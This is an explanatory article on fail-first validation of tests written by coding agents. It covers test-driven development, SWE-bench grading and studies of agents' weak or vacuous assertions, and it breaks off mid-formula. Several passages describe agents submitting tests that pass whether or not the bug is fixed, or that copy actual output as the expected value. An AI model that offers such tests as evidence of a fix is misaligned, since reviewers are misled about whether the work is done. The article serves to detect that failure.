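# Tests shown to fail before they are trusted: what fail-first validation guarantees for agent-written code

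## What it means to see a test fail before trusting it

Fail-first validation means running a software test on code with a known fault, and using the test to check the repair only if it fails on that code. Programmers have done this since the 1990s. It matters more now that language models repair software with little supervision, because they measure their progress largely by running tests, often ones they wrote themselves.

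An automated test is a short program that runs other code and checks the result with an assertion, a line that states what must be true at that point, such as that a result equals 2.5. If every assertion holds, the test passes and most tools mark it green. If an assertion is false or the code crashes, the test fails and is marked red. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) uses the older term "oracle" for the assertion because it determines whether the test passes. A test with no assertion still fails if the code crashes, but it never checks the output.

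When careful programmers fix a bug, they also add a test that will fail if the bug comes back. This is called a regression test, because a regression is the loss of something that used to work. Large projects have thousands of these tests and run them whenever somebody changes the code.

A coding agent is a language model that reads a code repository (a project's files and their history), edits files and runs commands in a loop until it submits a change. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which tools carry out each action and return the outcome to the model, until the model treats the task as complete. The agent usually starts from an issue, which is a bug report or a request in plain language, and ends with a pull request, a proposed change that the project's developers can review and merge. The code at the start is called the buggy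 version, and the agent's proposed change is called a candidate patch because nobody yet knows whether it is correct. Before submitting the patch, the agent has run some tests and seen them pass, so it matters how strongly those passes indicate that the patch is correct.

### An empty green result

The median of a list of numbers is the middle one once the list is in order. A list with an even number of entries has two middle values, and the usual rule, which the Python documentation's *statistics* page also gives, is to average them. Here is a function that forgets the rule:

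```python
def median(xs):
    return sorted(xs)[len(xs)//2]
```

The function sorts the list and returns the entry at position "length divided by two, rounded down", counting from zero. For [1, 3, 5], that is position 1, so it correctly returns 3. For [1, 2, 3, 4], that is position 2, so it returns 3 again, but the median is 2.5. The function works on every list of odd length but returns the wrong answer for any list of even length whose two middle values differ.

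Suppose a user reports that median([1, 2, 3, 4]) returns the wrong answer, and an agent tries to fix the function. The agent might write the following five tests. The first four make that same call and differ only in what they assert about the result.

| Test | What it demands | On the buggy version |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | the result is a number | passes |
| T2 | the result is not 3 | fails |
| T3 | the result equals 2.5 | fails |
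| T4 | the result equals 2 | fails |
| T5 | the test can import a function that only the new patch defines | fails |

Only T1 passes on the buggy version. If it passes again after the agent edits the function, that is no reason to think the bug is gone, because T1 would also pass if the agent had edited the wrong file or only added a comment.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, give a more realistic example of the same mistake. They imagine an agent repairing a date-formatting routine that mishandles locales, the settings that determine how dates appear in different countries. After editing the routine, the agent adds a test that imports the module and checks only that the routine returns a string. The test passes, but the buggy routine also returned strings, so the agent has learned only that it didn't break the import, not whether it fixed the locale bug.

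T1 and the string test are non-discriminating tests because each passes on both the buggy version and the candidate patch, so their results don't show whether the patch fixes the bug. A test is non-discriminating only relative to a particular bug. T1 would fail if someone rewrote median to return text, so it would be useful for detecting that bug.

A vacuous test, one that cannot fail whatever the code under test does, is worse. Programmers rarely write one on purpose. The most common cause is probably the mock, a stand-in that replaces part of the program during a test so that the test need not, say, contact a real server. If a test of median replaces median itself with a stand-in that always returns 2.5, and then asserts that the result is 2.5, the real function never runs. Banik and colleagues mention practitioners' complaints about whole test suites that mock the module they are supposed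 to check.

Every vacuous test is non-discriminating, and a careful reader can often spot one. T1 is harder to catch by reading because its code has nothing wrong with it, and whether it discriminates depends on what the buggy function returns. The simplest way to find out is to run it on the buggy function.

### From red and green to fail-to-pass

Programmers faced this problem long before coding agents existed, and their best-known answer is test-driven development. The programmer writes a test for behaviour the program does not have yet, runs it and watches it fail (red), then changes the code until the test passes (green). The programmer then tidies the code without altering what it does (refactor) and starts again with the next test. Kent Beck, the American programmer associated with the method, has always said that he rediscovered it. He remembered an old programming book that told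 readers to type out the output tape they expected and then program until the real tape matched. In *Canon TDD*, he dates the rediscovery to between 1994, when he wrote a testing framework called SUnit for a client, and October 1995, when he demonstrated the technique to a colleague at a conference in Austin.

The method spread through extreme programming, a style of software development in very short cycles that emerged in the late 1990s. A 1998 article on extreme programming said "we usually write the test first", according to a timeline on the website of the Agile Alliance, an association of practitioners. The habit soon became a rule, which Shore quotes as a saying in *The Art of Agile Development*: "Don't write any production code unless you have a failing test."

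The red step is useful even though the programmer already knows the feature does not exist. It confirms that there is work to do, shows that the testing machinery runs, and exposes a test that would pass without the feature. *A red-green-refactor checklist* (2019), written for learners, breaks the step into questions: did you run the test, did it fail, did it fail because of an assertion, and was it the last assertion? The third question matters because a test can also fail from a crash or a missing file.

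Beck's list of common mistakes includes three ways to get a test that passes without showing that the code is correct. People write tests without assertions to raise their coverage figures (the share of the code that the tests run). They delete assertions until the test passes. Or they copy the program's output into the test as the expected value, which Beck says defeats the double checking that gives the method much of its value. In the median example, the last mistake would produce a test with 3 as its expected value. That test is worse than useless, because it passes on the buggy version and would fail on a correct fix. Checking that the test failed before fixing the code would have caught the mistake.

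Seeing a test fail is easy when fixing a bug because the broken code already exists, whereas for a new feature the programmer has to imagine the missing behaviour. The Agile Alliance lists "test driven bug fixing" among the skills of an intermediate practitioner, which means writing a test that exposes a defect before correcting the code. Fail-first validation turns this habit into a condition that a test must meet.

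Tests in Beck's cycle help a programmer think. Acceptance test-driven development, a related practice, also uses tests to determine whether the work is done. Before coding starts, customers, developers and testers agree on what the software must do and write it down as tests. For a library system, one test might read, "Given a book that is on the shelf, when a registered member checks it out, then the catalogue shows it as checked out." A condition like this, which work must meet before it is accepted, is called an acceptance criterion, and it gives whoever does the work a reason to care about passing the test.

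Coding agents got their acceptance criteria in 2023, when Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, published a benchmark of 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects. They started from about 90,000 pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub and kept those that developers had merged, that resolved an issue and that also changed the project's test files. Each such pull request splits into two parts, the new tests and the rest. The rest is the reference fix, the developers' own accepted repair. Jimenez and colleagues then put the new tests into the old code, ran them, applied the reference fix and ran them again. That gave every test two results, and the pairs sort the tests into four lists, of which the grading uses two:

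- A fail-to-pass test fails on the buggy version and passes on a fixed version. In SWE-bench the fixed version is always the one with the reference fix.
- A pass-to-pass test passes both before and after the fix. It guards behaviour that the fix should leave alone.

The benchmark excluded pull requests that had no fail-to-pass test. It also excluded those whose tests call a function or class introduced by the reference fix, as T5 calls one introduced by the agent's patch. The issue seldom gives that name, so an agent would have to guess it. The remaining tasks have a median of one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. A few very large tasks raise the mean number of fail-to-pass tests to 9.1.

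T3 is a fail-to-pass test for any patch that averages the two middle values. T1 is pass-to-pass for the same patch, as is a test that median([1, 3, 5]) equals 3. T1 is a legitimate but weak guard against regressions. It becomes a non-discriminating test when somebody offers it as evidence that the bug is fixed.

Grading an agent is then automatic. The agent receives the issue and the buggy version and submits a patch. The benchmark's software applies the patch, adds the developers' tests and runs both lists. The developers' tests are held-out tests, meaning the agent never sees them while it works. The task counts as solved only if every test on both lists passes, and a test that did not run counts as failed. In *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which announced a subset of 500 tasks that professional developers had screened for fairness, OpenAI reasons that an edit solves the issue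 if the fail-to-pass tests pass, and that it has not broken anything unrelated if the pass-to-pass tests pass. The first conclusion is a lot to draw from what is often a single test.

The scheme is still used beyond its original dataset. OpenAI stopped using the screened subset in February 2026, for reasons it gave in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, but successors listed in *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) extend the design to other programming languages, issues with images and longer tasks. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) calls the SWE-bench family the de facto standard for grading this kind of work, and *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) applies the original all-or-nothing rule.

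### When the agent writes the test as well

People wrote the tests in SWE-bench, other people accepted the accompanying fixes, and the tests were run with and without those fixes long before any agent saw the tasks. A live bug report comes with none of this. In *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models*, Jiang, Lo and Liu (2025) distinguish issue resolution from older research on automatic program repair because resolving an issue doesn't assume there is already a test that triggers the bug. Someone has to write any such test, and increasingly that is the agent.

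Agents write tests about as often as people do. Milanese and colleagues compared 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java projects and found that 60.1% of those in which an agent took part changed test code, against 59.4% of the rest. These overall rates obscure a difference, because projects that use agents a lot differ from projects that don't. Within a single project, and for changes of equal size, the odds that a pull request touched tests were 1.65 times higher when an agent took part. Agents also added new tests more often than people did, and changed or deleted old ones less often. Milanese and colleagues also cite a count from February 2026 that found traces of agent use in between 22% and 29% of about 128,000 active GitHub repositories.

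People have long worried about having the same author write both the code and its tests. The Agile Alliance's timeline opens with a 1976 book in which Glenford Myers stated as an axiom that "a developer should never test their own code". Test-driven development went against this axiom, and the red step is part of what made that defensible, because the programmer had to commit to an expected result before there was any code to copy it from. An agent that patches first and tests afterwards lacks this protection. If it misreads the issue, it can put the same misreading into both the patch and the test, and the two will agree. Banik and colleagues point to controlled experiments in which language models, asked to write assertions, frequently recorded what the program did instead of what it should have done, which repeats Beck's copied value without any intent to cheat.

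Banik and colleagues sorted 86,156 changes that agents had made to test files between December 2024 and July 2025, and found weak assertions or none in 80.2% of them. The figure overstates the problem somewhat because it counts changes rather than whole files, so it can include an edit to a file that already had good assertions. For newly created files, where the change is the whole file, the share with strong assertions ranged from 18% for OpenAI's Codex to 67% for Anthropic's Claude Code. Both products have changed since then.

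Counting assertions also cannot show whether a test detects the bug. Banik and colleagues classified tests by their wording and defined a check on the type of a result as a strong signal. T1 is such a check, so it would be classified as strong even though it passes on the buggy version. Xu and Wu instead took the checks that had passed for an agent during its repairs and reran each one on the buggy version, the candidate patch and the reference fix. They found that 46.0% carried no information about the bug the agent was supposed to fix.

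## How the check is carried out

For the median function, fail-first validation takes a couple of minutes by hand. The programmer makes a second copy of the project as it stood before the fix, copies the new test file into it and runs the test in both places. With Git, the program most software projects use to store their history, the commands look something like this:

```
git worktree add ../buggy 4f2a91c          # a clean copy of the old code
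cp tests/test_median.py ../buggy/tests/    # the test and nothing else
(cd ../buggy && python -m pytest tests/test_median.py)   # should fail
python -m pytest tests/test_median.py                    # should pass
```

The string 4f2a91c identifies a commit, a saved state of the whole project. Naming the exact commit is useful because "the code before the fix" could mean last month's release, this morning's shared copy or the agent's half-edited folder. An agent that edits the function before testing it has already overwritten the buggy version in its own folder, so that version must be rebuilt.

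When agents do the repairs, a program has to do all this unattended. It needs to:

1. record which commit is the buggy version, and which libraries and settings it runs with;
2. separate the agent's test files from its changes to production code (the code that users of the program run);
3. apply only the test files to a clean copy of the buggy version;
4. run the tests and record, for each one, whether it failed and how;
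5. apply the candidate patch and run the identical tests again;
6. repeat the runs, in case a result was luck.

The libraries and settings matter because any difference between the two runs could cause the failure. If one run uses a newer library or can reach the network, the test may fail for a reason unrelated to the bug. Xu and Wu therefore run every version in a fresh container, a disposable, isolated copy of an operating system with the project's software already installed. Every container starts from the image the agent used, and no run inherits files from an earlier one.

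It is also easy to run the wrong code. Python may import median from the folder where the package was once installed instead of from the copy next to the test, and then both commands above test the same function. The usual symptom is that the two results agree when they should differ. Printing the location of the imported file shows which copy was tested.

### Moving the test without the fix

Xu and Wu give the most detailed account of an automated version, which they built to study agents rather than to guard a project. Their software intercepts every command the agent issues after its first edit to production code. A classifier sorts these commands into runs of the project's own tests, scripts whose code determines a pass or fail, scripts that only print output for the model to read, and everything else. The classifier agreed with one researcher's hand labels on 92.8% of 111 commands. The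 difference between checking a result and printing it also matters for acceptance criteria, because a script that prints median([1, 2, 3, 4]) cannot pass or fail until somebody writes down that the answer should be 2.5.

For each check, the software saves the command, its output and the exact state of the agent's files. It then splits the agent's changes into a production patch and a test-only patch, which holds the new or altered tests and any helper files and sample data they need. It applies the test-only patch to the buggy version, the candidate and the reference fix, and runs the same command on each. Outside a benchmark there is no reference fix, so a live check uses only the buggy version and the candidate.

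If the split mistakenly puts part of the fix in the test-only patch, the "buggy" copy no longer has the bug, so a good test passes there and looks useless. If the split leaves a helper file out of that patch, the test fails because the file is missing, and a useless test appears to have caught the bug. The second mistake is more dangerous because it lets a bad test through.

Xu and Wu decide which changes belong in the test-only patch by comparing the path of each changed file with the places where the project normally keeps tests. They also keep a list of files the agent created. The patch includes temporary files that a test reads, as well as edits to existing tests, which are recorded as differences from the repository's version. Sometimes the patch is empty because the agent ran a test the project already had. Xu and Wu replay those checks too, reasoning that choosing an existing test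 is also a decision about what to check.

Separating tests from other code by file location works less well in projects that put both in the same file. Rust programmers, for example, usually put small tests at the bottom of the file they test, so a tool would have to split the file.

### What kind of red

A test runner reports its result to other programs as an exit code, which is zero for success and non-zero otherwise. Pytest, the Python runner in the commands above, returns 1 if a test fails. It also returns a non-zero code if it cannot import the test file or finds no tests. A script that checks only for a non-zero code will count all three cases as a failing test.

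Suppose the agent puts T1 (the result is a number) and T5 (which imports a function from the new patch) in one file, with the import at the top. On the buggy version, Python stops at the import, so neither test runs. Both pass on the candidate. A program that counts "did not run" as a failure will list T1 as a fail-to-pass test for the candidate, even though T1 passes on the buggy version when run on its own. This is why step 4 checks how each test failed, not just whether it failed.

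*MULTI-SWT-BENCH* (Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 1,963 issues in eight programming languages. The agent gets an issue and the buggy version of the code, and must write tests that reproduce the problem without fixing it. An attempt succeeds if at least one of its tests fails on the buggy version and passes with the reference fix, and none of its tests fail once that fix is in place. Kusama and colleagues ran 12 combinations of agent and model on a subset of 340 issues and looked closely at some of the failures.

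In one attempt at an issue from Day.js, a JavaScript date library, the agent created a test file and left it empty. Because the file contained no tests, the test runner reported a failed suite both before and after the reference fix. In another case, from Ponyc, the compiler for the Pony language, a late edit by the agent defined the same test twice, so the test file no longer compiled on either version. Anyone who looked only at the run on the buggy version would have seen a failure in both cases.

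The Day.js and Ponyc files also fail on the fixed version, so that run exposes them. It does not expose T5, because the candidate supplies the missing name, so import errors like T5's need separate handling. Xu and Wu flag any test that depends on a name from the agent's own patch and classify the result as "not comparable", together with timeouts, missing temporary files and containers that would not start. Of the 2,933 checks that had passed for their agents, 370, or about one in eight, were classified this way. An automatic gate needs a policy for a group this large, and the cautious one is to send the test back and ask for one that calls only functions both versions have.

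A test can fail at its assertion for a reason unrelated to the bug, and the exit code won't show this, so the failure message is worth reading. T3 should report that 3 does not equal 2.5, which is what the user complained about. In a successful attempt at the Day.js issue, the test failed on the buggy version with "Infinity years ago" where the issue called for "4 months ago".

### Running it more than once

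A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, perhaps because it depends on timing or on a remote server. It can get through fail-first validation by luck. If it fails with probability *p* on any run, whatever the code, the chance that it fails on the buggy version and then passes on the candidate is *p*(1 − *p*), which can be as high as 25%. If the gate runs the test *n* times on each version and requires *n* failures followed by *n* passes, the chance falls to [*p*(1 − *p*)]ⁿ.

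| How often the test fails at random | Gets through, one run on each version | Gets through, three runs on each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 100 | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 1 time in 10 | 9% | 0.07% |
| 1 time in 2 | 25% | 1.6% |

The formula assumes that the runs are independent. A test that fails only around midnight will fail all three runs if they take place then.

Xu and Wu replayed each check once on each version. To catch unstable checks, they compared the replay on the candidate with the result the agent had originally seen and discarded a check if the two disagreed, which removed only 15. This probably undercounts the unstable checks, since a check that fails one time in ten would still match its earlier pass nine times out of ten. They also had no second run on the buggy version, where one chance failure is enough to make a check look informative.

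It is better not to write such tests at all. The maintainers of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, forbid agents to put fixed waiting times in tests. A test should wait for the condition it checks, because a pause long enough on one machine may be too short on another.

### Which broken version to use

Bun also has a clear fail-first rule in CLAUDE.md, a file that coding agents read before they start work. Bun's maintainers require whoever writes a test to run it twice, once on the copy of Bun already installed on the machine and once on a new build that includes the change. A test that passes on the installed copy is "NOT VALID". The maintainers also ban tests that only check that the word "panic" is absent from the output, which they say will never fail in the project's automated runs.

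The installed copy of Bun is a convenient stand-in for the buggy version because it is already compiled, but it is older than the code the agent patched. If somebody else has fixed the bug since that version, a test can fail on the installed copy and pass on the new build even though the agent's patch does nothing. If the bug was introduced after that version, a good test passes on the installed copy and is rejected. Building the commit just before the patch avoids both problems but requires compiling Bun a second time.

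A second mistake, which the file warns about, is to run "bun test" on its own after editing the source. That command uses the installed copy of Bun, so the agent would be testing code without its changes. Agents have to use a different command, which compiles the source first. The file makes an exception for type declarations, the files that describe Bun's functions to programmers' tools, because they don't need compiling. For changes to these files, the installed copy can't serve as the buggy version, because the test reads the new declarations whichever copy of Bun runs it. To check that the test fails without the change, the author would have to restore the old declarations.

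Bun's maintainers use an agent that follows this rule. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bought Bun in December 2025, Bun's founder Jarred Sumner wrote that a bot running Claude Code had the most merged pull requests of any account in the repository over the previous several months. The team used the bot mostly to fix bugs, and its pull requests included tests that failed on the installed version and passed on the fixed build.

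The bot seems to have become more independent since. According to notes at jc-aiwiki on a 2026 talk by Sumner and Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, it now tries to reproduce every new issue before a person has looked at it. It cannot open a pull request unless its test fails on the previous version and passes on the fix. The team does not merge everything the bot submits, and the hard part of the job is now deciding whether a fix is the right one. These notes are second-hand, so the details may be off. The number of merged pull requests shows that the maintainers find the bot useful, but not how many of its tests would catch a subtly wrong fix.

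#### Before any patch exists

The check is simplest before anyone has started on the repair, because the working folder still holds the buggy code and there is no fix to separate from the test. Anthropic recommends this order in its course material for engineers who use Claude. The engineer asks Claude to reproduce the bug as a test, runs the test, confirms that it fails for the expected reason and commits it. The engineer asks for a fix only after that, with the test files locked. Because the commit records the test before the fix, anyone can later check out that commit and watch the test fail.

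A test with this history can pass while the bug remains, so the course material goes too far in calling a pass "proof the bug is gone." T2 would qualify just as well as T3, but it asserts only that the result is not 3 and passes when median returns any other value, including a wrong one.

Some teams automate only this first half. Metabase (2026), a company that makes software for querying and charting data, runs a bot that tries to reproduce reported issues before anyone fixes them. If the result is inconclusive, the bot tries again, up to three attempts in total. If it reproduces the issue, it writes a failing test for the developer who will fix it. The test and the fix then have different authors, so a misreading of the issue is less likely to end up in both.

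Research systems also use fail-first checks to filter tests. Agentless, which Xu and Wu describe as a fixed pipeline of localisation, repair and patch validation, has a language model write several scripts that should reproduce the issue. Each script prints one message if the bug appears, another if the behaviour is right and a third if something else goes wrong. Agentless runs the scripts on the unmodified repository and keeps only those that report the bug. It later uses one of these scripts to help choose among its candidate patches. The third message roughly records the kind of failure, but only if the model wrote the script properly.

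The check must confirm that a test can pass, as well as that it fails on the buggy version. A test that can never pass, like the Ponyc file that no longer compiled, gets through any filter that requires only a failure, and if nobody notices, the agent may spend a long time trying to make it pass.

#### After the patch exists

A reviewer often receives the test and the fix together in a finished pull request. The reviewer then does the check in reverse order by keeping the new tests, putting back the old production files, confirming that the tests fail, and restoring the fix. The runs with and without the fix differ only by the patch, which avoids the problem with Bun's older installed copy.

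Reverting a patch that makes several changes can cause tests to fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose the agent corrected median and also renamed it. If the reviewer restores the old files, every test, including T1, fails because the new name is missing. The reviewer can run a better check by undoing only the line that averages the two middle values and keeping the new name. That version was never released, but it differs from the candidate only in the behaviour being tested.

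#### When the feature doesn't exist yet

For a new feature, the "broken" version is the program without the feature. Sometimes a test's failure on that version is still informative. In one Multi-SWT-Bench task, a user of Express, a web server framework, asked for errors in asynchronous request handlers to reach the framework's error handling automatically. The old version could already run such handlers, so a test could make one throw an error and check what happened next.

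More often the test calls a function nobody has written, and it fails in the same way as T5. That failure reveals very little about the test. If a project has no `mode` function, a test that imports `mode` and checks nothing fails now and passes as soon as the function exists, however badly it works. The programmer can fix this by first adding a stub, a function with the right name and an empty body. The import then succeeds on the old code, so the test that checks nothing passes and the gate rejects it. A test that `mode([1, 1, 2])` equals 1 still fails, but now at its assertion.

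Agents seem to find it somewhat harder to write tests for new features than for bug fixes, though the evidence is thin. Kusama and colleagues broke down the results of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, in three agents. The success rate was lower for new features in 14 of the 18 combinations of agent and language that had both kinds of task. In Go, OpenAI's Codex succeeded on 47% of bug fixes and 15% of new features, but another agent succeeded on 21% of bug fixes and 40% of new features. Some of the groups are small, and Kusama and colleagues saw no consistent order between the two kinds of task.

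### Where it gets stuck

Some bugs are hard to reproduce even when the report is excellent. The Day.js issue gave a precise date and the output the user expected, "4 months ago". That output is correct only if the current date is about four months after the date in the report, so the test has to freeze the clock. It also has to load two plugins that cause the bug when used together. In one attempt, the agent did both and produced a good fail-to-pass test. In other attempts at the same issue, it submitted an empty file twice and no new test once.

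Even the best combination that Kusama and colleagues tried, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, produced a test that failed on the buggy version for only 89% of the issues. For the other 11%, a team that requires such a test must either leave the bug alone or make an exception and accept a fix on other grounds, such as a careful reading of the code. I expect the share of issues without a failing test to be higher for bugs that depend on rare timing or on one customer's data, because the benchmark only includes issues for which the developers had written a working test.

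A later edit can also break a test that has passed the check. In the Express task, the agent began with a test that reproduced the problem but violated the project's lint rules, which are automatic checks of coding style. To satisfy them, the agent replaced an asynchronous function that throws an error with an ordinary function that returns a failed promise, JavaScript's object for a result that arrives later. The reference fix handles only functions declared as asynchronous, although the two forms look interchangeable. Kusama and colleagues reran both tests and found that the original failed before the reference fix and passed after it, while the revised test failed both times. The Ponyc test also worked until the later edit added the duplicate. Any edit to a test, even a cosmetic one, therefore requires running the whole check again, so it makes sense to finish linting before committing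 the test.

In the oddest case, an agent wrote four tests for a bug in Catch2, a C++ testing framework. A user had reported that under certain conditions Catch2 did not correctly report an unexpected exception as a test failure. All four tests failed on the buggy version and passed with the reference fix, as fail-first validation requires, but the benchmark still counted the attempt as unsuccessful.

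Catch2 already had a test that runs a large part of the project's test suite and compares its output with a saved copy. The agent's tests added new lines to that output and changed its totals. For example, the number of failed test cases, which includes tests that fail on purpose, rose from 69 to 71. The existing test therefore failed even with the reference fix in place, and the benchmark's rules don't allow any test to fail once the fix is applied.

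A developer who knew the project would have updated the saved copy in the same change. An agent has to discover that the copy exists, so Kusama and colleagues recommend looking at how a project collects its tests and running its wider checks after adding a test. Whoever operates the gate can catch the problem with one extra run of the existing tests on the buggy version, with and without the new ones. If an old test fails only when the new tests are present, the candidate patch did not cause the failure. Without that run, a gate could easily reject a correct fix because the new tests had changed a total.

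### What it costs

Replaying the checks takes little machine time. Xu and Wu also ran a live version of their system, which replayed each distinct passing check on the buggy code while the agent was still working and reported the result to the agent. The replays took a median of 11.0 seconds per repair attempt, or 3.3% of its running time. Attempts with this feedback lasted 440 seconds on average, against 381 seconds when the agent got only a general reminder to think about its evidence. The agent probably spent much of that extra minute on further work, and it also made slightly more calls to the model.

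Those figures come from Python projects, which need no compiling. In a compiled project, the buggy version and the candidate each need a build, and builds can be so slow that the maintainers of Bun tell agents never to set a time limit on its builds. Repeating a test three times takes little time by comparison, as long as the gate repeats only the new tests.

Producing a test worth checking can cost more than checking it. In the experiments by Kusama and colleagues, having a model write tests for one issue cost between about 2 cents and $1.15 on average at list prices, depending on the model and the agent. The most expensive combination reproduced the most issues, at 65%, but a model costing under 2 cents per issue reproduced 55% in one agent.

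## What one failure and one pass prove

Suppose a test has cleared the check, meaning it failed at its assertion on the buggy version, passed on the candidate patch, and gave the same results on repeated runs. Some notation makes it easier to state what follows from this.

Let A(T) be the set of all possible versions of the code on which test T passes. This set is well defined as long as T always gives the same result on the same version. In Xu and Wu's notation, B is the buggy version and S is the candidate. T fails on B and passes on S, so B is outside A(T) and S is in it.

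Only two conclusions follow. T is not vacuous, because it fails on at least one program. B and S also differ in some way that T detects, because otherwise T would have given the same result on both.

The argument holds only if T is the same test in both runs. If the agent edits T in between, the failure and the pass come from different tests, and B and S could even be identical. A changed library or a flaky result causes the same problem. The software that decides whether T passed must also be independent of the patch. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an early repair experiment on the PHP interpreter in which the patched interpreter was used to help decide whether its own tests passed. In a setup like that, a patch could turn a failure into a pass by breaking the software that checks the result.

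The order of the runs doesn't affect what they prove, so a reviewer who undoes a finished patch and reruns the test learns the same two facts as a programmer who saw the test fail first.

### Accepted programs and correct programs

Let C be the set of correct programs. An ideal test would accept exactly the programs in C. Fail-first validation does not show that A(T) = C, so T may accept incorrect fixes, reject correct ones, or both. Four versions of the median function illustrate both problems.

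| Version of median | Result for [1, 2, 3, 4] | T1: a number | T2: not 3 | T3: equals 2.5 | T4: equals 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| takes the upper middle value (buggy version) | 3 | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| takes the lower middle value | 2 | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| returns 2.5 for every list | 2.5 | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| averages the two middle values (correct) | 2.5 | passes | passes | passes | fails |

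T2, T3 and T4 all fail on the buggy version and pass on at least one other version, so each can get through fail-first validation. Yet T2 accepts two incorrect versions, T3 accepts one, and T4 rejects the only correct version. T3 is the best of the three, but it cannot rule out a function that ignores its input because it makes only one call.

T can fail on B and pass on S because of a difference unrelated to the bug. For [1, 2, 3, 4], the buggy function returns 3 as an integer. Suppose the agent misreads the issue as a complaint about types, makes the function return 3.0, and writes a test that the result is a floating-point number. The test fails on B and passes on S, as the check requires, but the function still returns the wrong median.

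*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives a subtler example from Django, a Python framework for building websites. A database lookup was supposed to accept only True and False. An agent added a test and a check that raised an error if the value was not in the pair (True, False). Python treats the integer 1 as equal to True, so the check still let 1 through. A test that tried the word "yes" would presumably fail on the old code and pass on the patched code, but the developers' held-out test failed on the patch.

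B, S and T don't determine what belongs in C. Python's standard library has two functions, median_high and median_low, which return the larger and the smaller of the two middle values. The buggy function is a correct implementation of median_high, and T4 is a correct test for median_low. T3's failure on the buggy function shows only that the two are inconsistent. The programmer trusts T3 over the function because of the bug report and the usual definition of a median.

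For real software, it can be hard to tell which programs belong in C. Wu and colleagues review a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five judgments of each. All five agreed on 118 patches (62%). The developers did not maintain the projects, so some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity. C also usually contains many different programs. In another study Wu and colleagues review, 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed in their text from the project developers' own patches, and some changed a different part of the code. A test that fits only the project developers' version can therefore reject a correct patch.

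#### Several tests together

A suite accepts a patch only if every test passes. As Wu and colleagues point out, adding a test can therefore only shrink the set of accepted patches or leave it unchanged, provided the candidate patches stay the same and the tests are stable. If the agent resumes work with the larger suite, it may write different patches, and it may run out of time before it finds a correct one.

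A file that contains T1 and T3 fails on the buggy version only because of T3, which is one more reason for a gate to record each test's result separately.

Tests that each fail first can also be impossible to pass together. T3 and T4 both fail on the buggy version, but one expects 2.5 and the other 2 for the same list, so no program can pass both. Running them on the candidate exposes the conflict but doesn't show which test to drop.

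At the other extreme, a whole test suite can pass on both the buggy version and the repaired one. *StatePortal* (2026), a study of testing for interactive software, looks at repairs for which the project had no fail-to-pass test. The defects were visible on screen, much as a player might see an object in a game pass through a wall. The existing tests still ran, but they checked nothing that differed between the two versions.

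### Outcomes on three versions

In a benchmark, researchers can run T on a third program, the reference fix, which Xu and Wu call G, for gold. The developers believed G belongs to C, so running T on it gives one piece of information about whether T accepts correct programs.

A test that passes on the candidate can have four combinations of results on the other two versions, and Xu and Wu name each one. The table also classifies the test relative to the reference fix, using the terms that *SWE-Tester* (Soni, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) defines for tests that reproduce issues. Those terms depend only on the test's results on the code before and after the reference fix.

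| Buggy version | Candidate | Reference fix | Role, according to Xu and Wu | Relative to the reference fix | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fails | passes | passes | gold-aligned bug-discriminating | fail-to-pass | T2, T3 |
| fails | passes | fails | candidate-specific | fail-to-fail | T4 |
| passes | passes | passes | regression-only | pass-to-pass | T1 |
| passes | passes | fails | misleading | pass-to-fail | "the result equals 3" |

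The examples assume that the reference fix averages the two middle values. The candidate does the same for T1, T2 and T3. For T4, it returns the lower middle value, so the candidate and the test contain the same mistake. The last example is the copied-output test that Beck warned about, paired with a candidate that changes only a comment.

T5 has no row because it produces the kind of import error that Xu and Wu exclude as not comparable. Judged by its results alone, it would be candidate-specific, since it also fails on the reference fix unless the developers happened to give their function the same name. Soni and colleagues count any error as a failure, so T5 would be fail-to-fail under their rule.

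Xu and Wu assign the categories in a fixed order. They first label any check that did not pass for the agent a "diagnostic negative", whatever happens when they replay it. They then remove flaky and non-comparable checks, and assign one of the four roles only to the checks that remain.

A test's role depends on the versions of the code it is run against. *StatePortal* makes this point about fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass labels, which describe a test relative to a specific pair of versions and which only running the test can establish. T4 is candidate-specific when the patch returns 2. If the agent then corrects the patch to average the middle values, T4 fails on the new candidate and becomes a diagnostic negative, although the test itself has not changed.

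The roles also don't show whether the patch is correct. The test for a floating-point result, paired with the patch that returns 3.0, fails on the buggy version and passes on both the candidate patch and the reference fix. That makes the test gold-aligned bug-discriminating, the best role available, even though the patch still has the bug. Conversely, if the developers' repair returned the exact fraction 5/2, the same test would fail on the reference fix and be candidate-specific, even when paired with a correct patch that returns 2.5. Xu and Wu acknowledge that their roles are less reliable where the reference fix is incomplete or several fixes are valid.

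Three versions also don't distinguish T2 from T3. The incorrect patch that returns 2 would, because it passes T2 and fails T3. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) uses deliberately incorrect fixes in this way to divide fail-to-pass tests into rigorous and lax ones.

A live gate has no reference fix, so it has only the first two columns of results. It can reject regression-only and misleading tests, because both pass on the buggy version, but it cannot distinguish T3 from T4. After a successful check, Xu and Wu's live system reports to the agent that the check distinguishes the two versions, and rightly adds that "one check does not establish complete correctness."

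### How much a pass should change the odds

A pass can still be good evidence without being proof. Bayes' rule gives its strength. It starts with a prior, the probability that the patch is right before anyone runs the test, and adjusts it according to how often right and wrong patches pass:

P(right | pass) = P(right) × P(pass | right) / [P(right) × P(pass | right) + P(wrong) × P(pass | wrong)]

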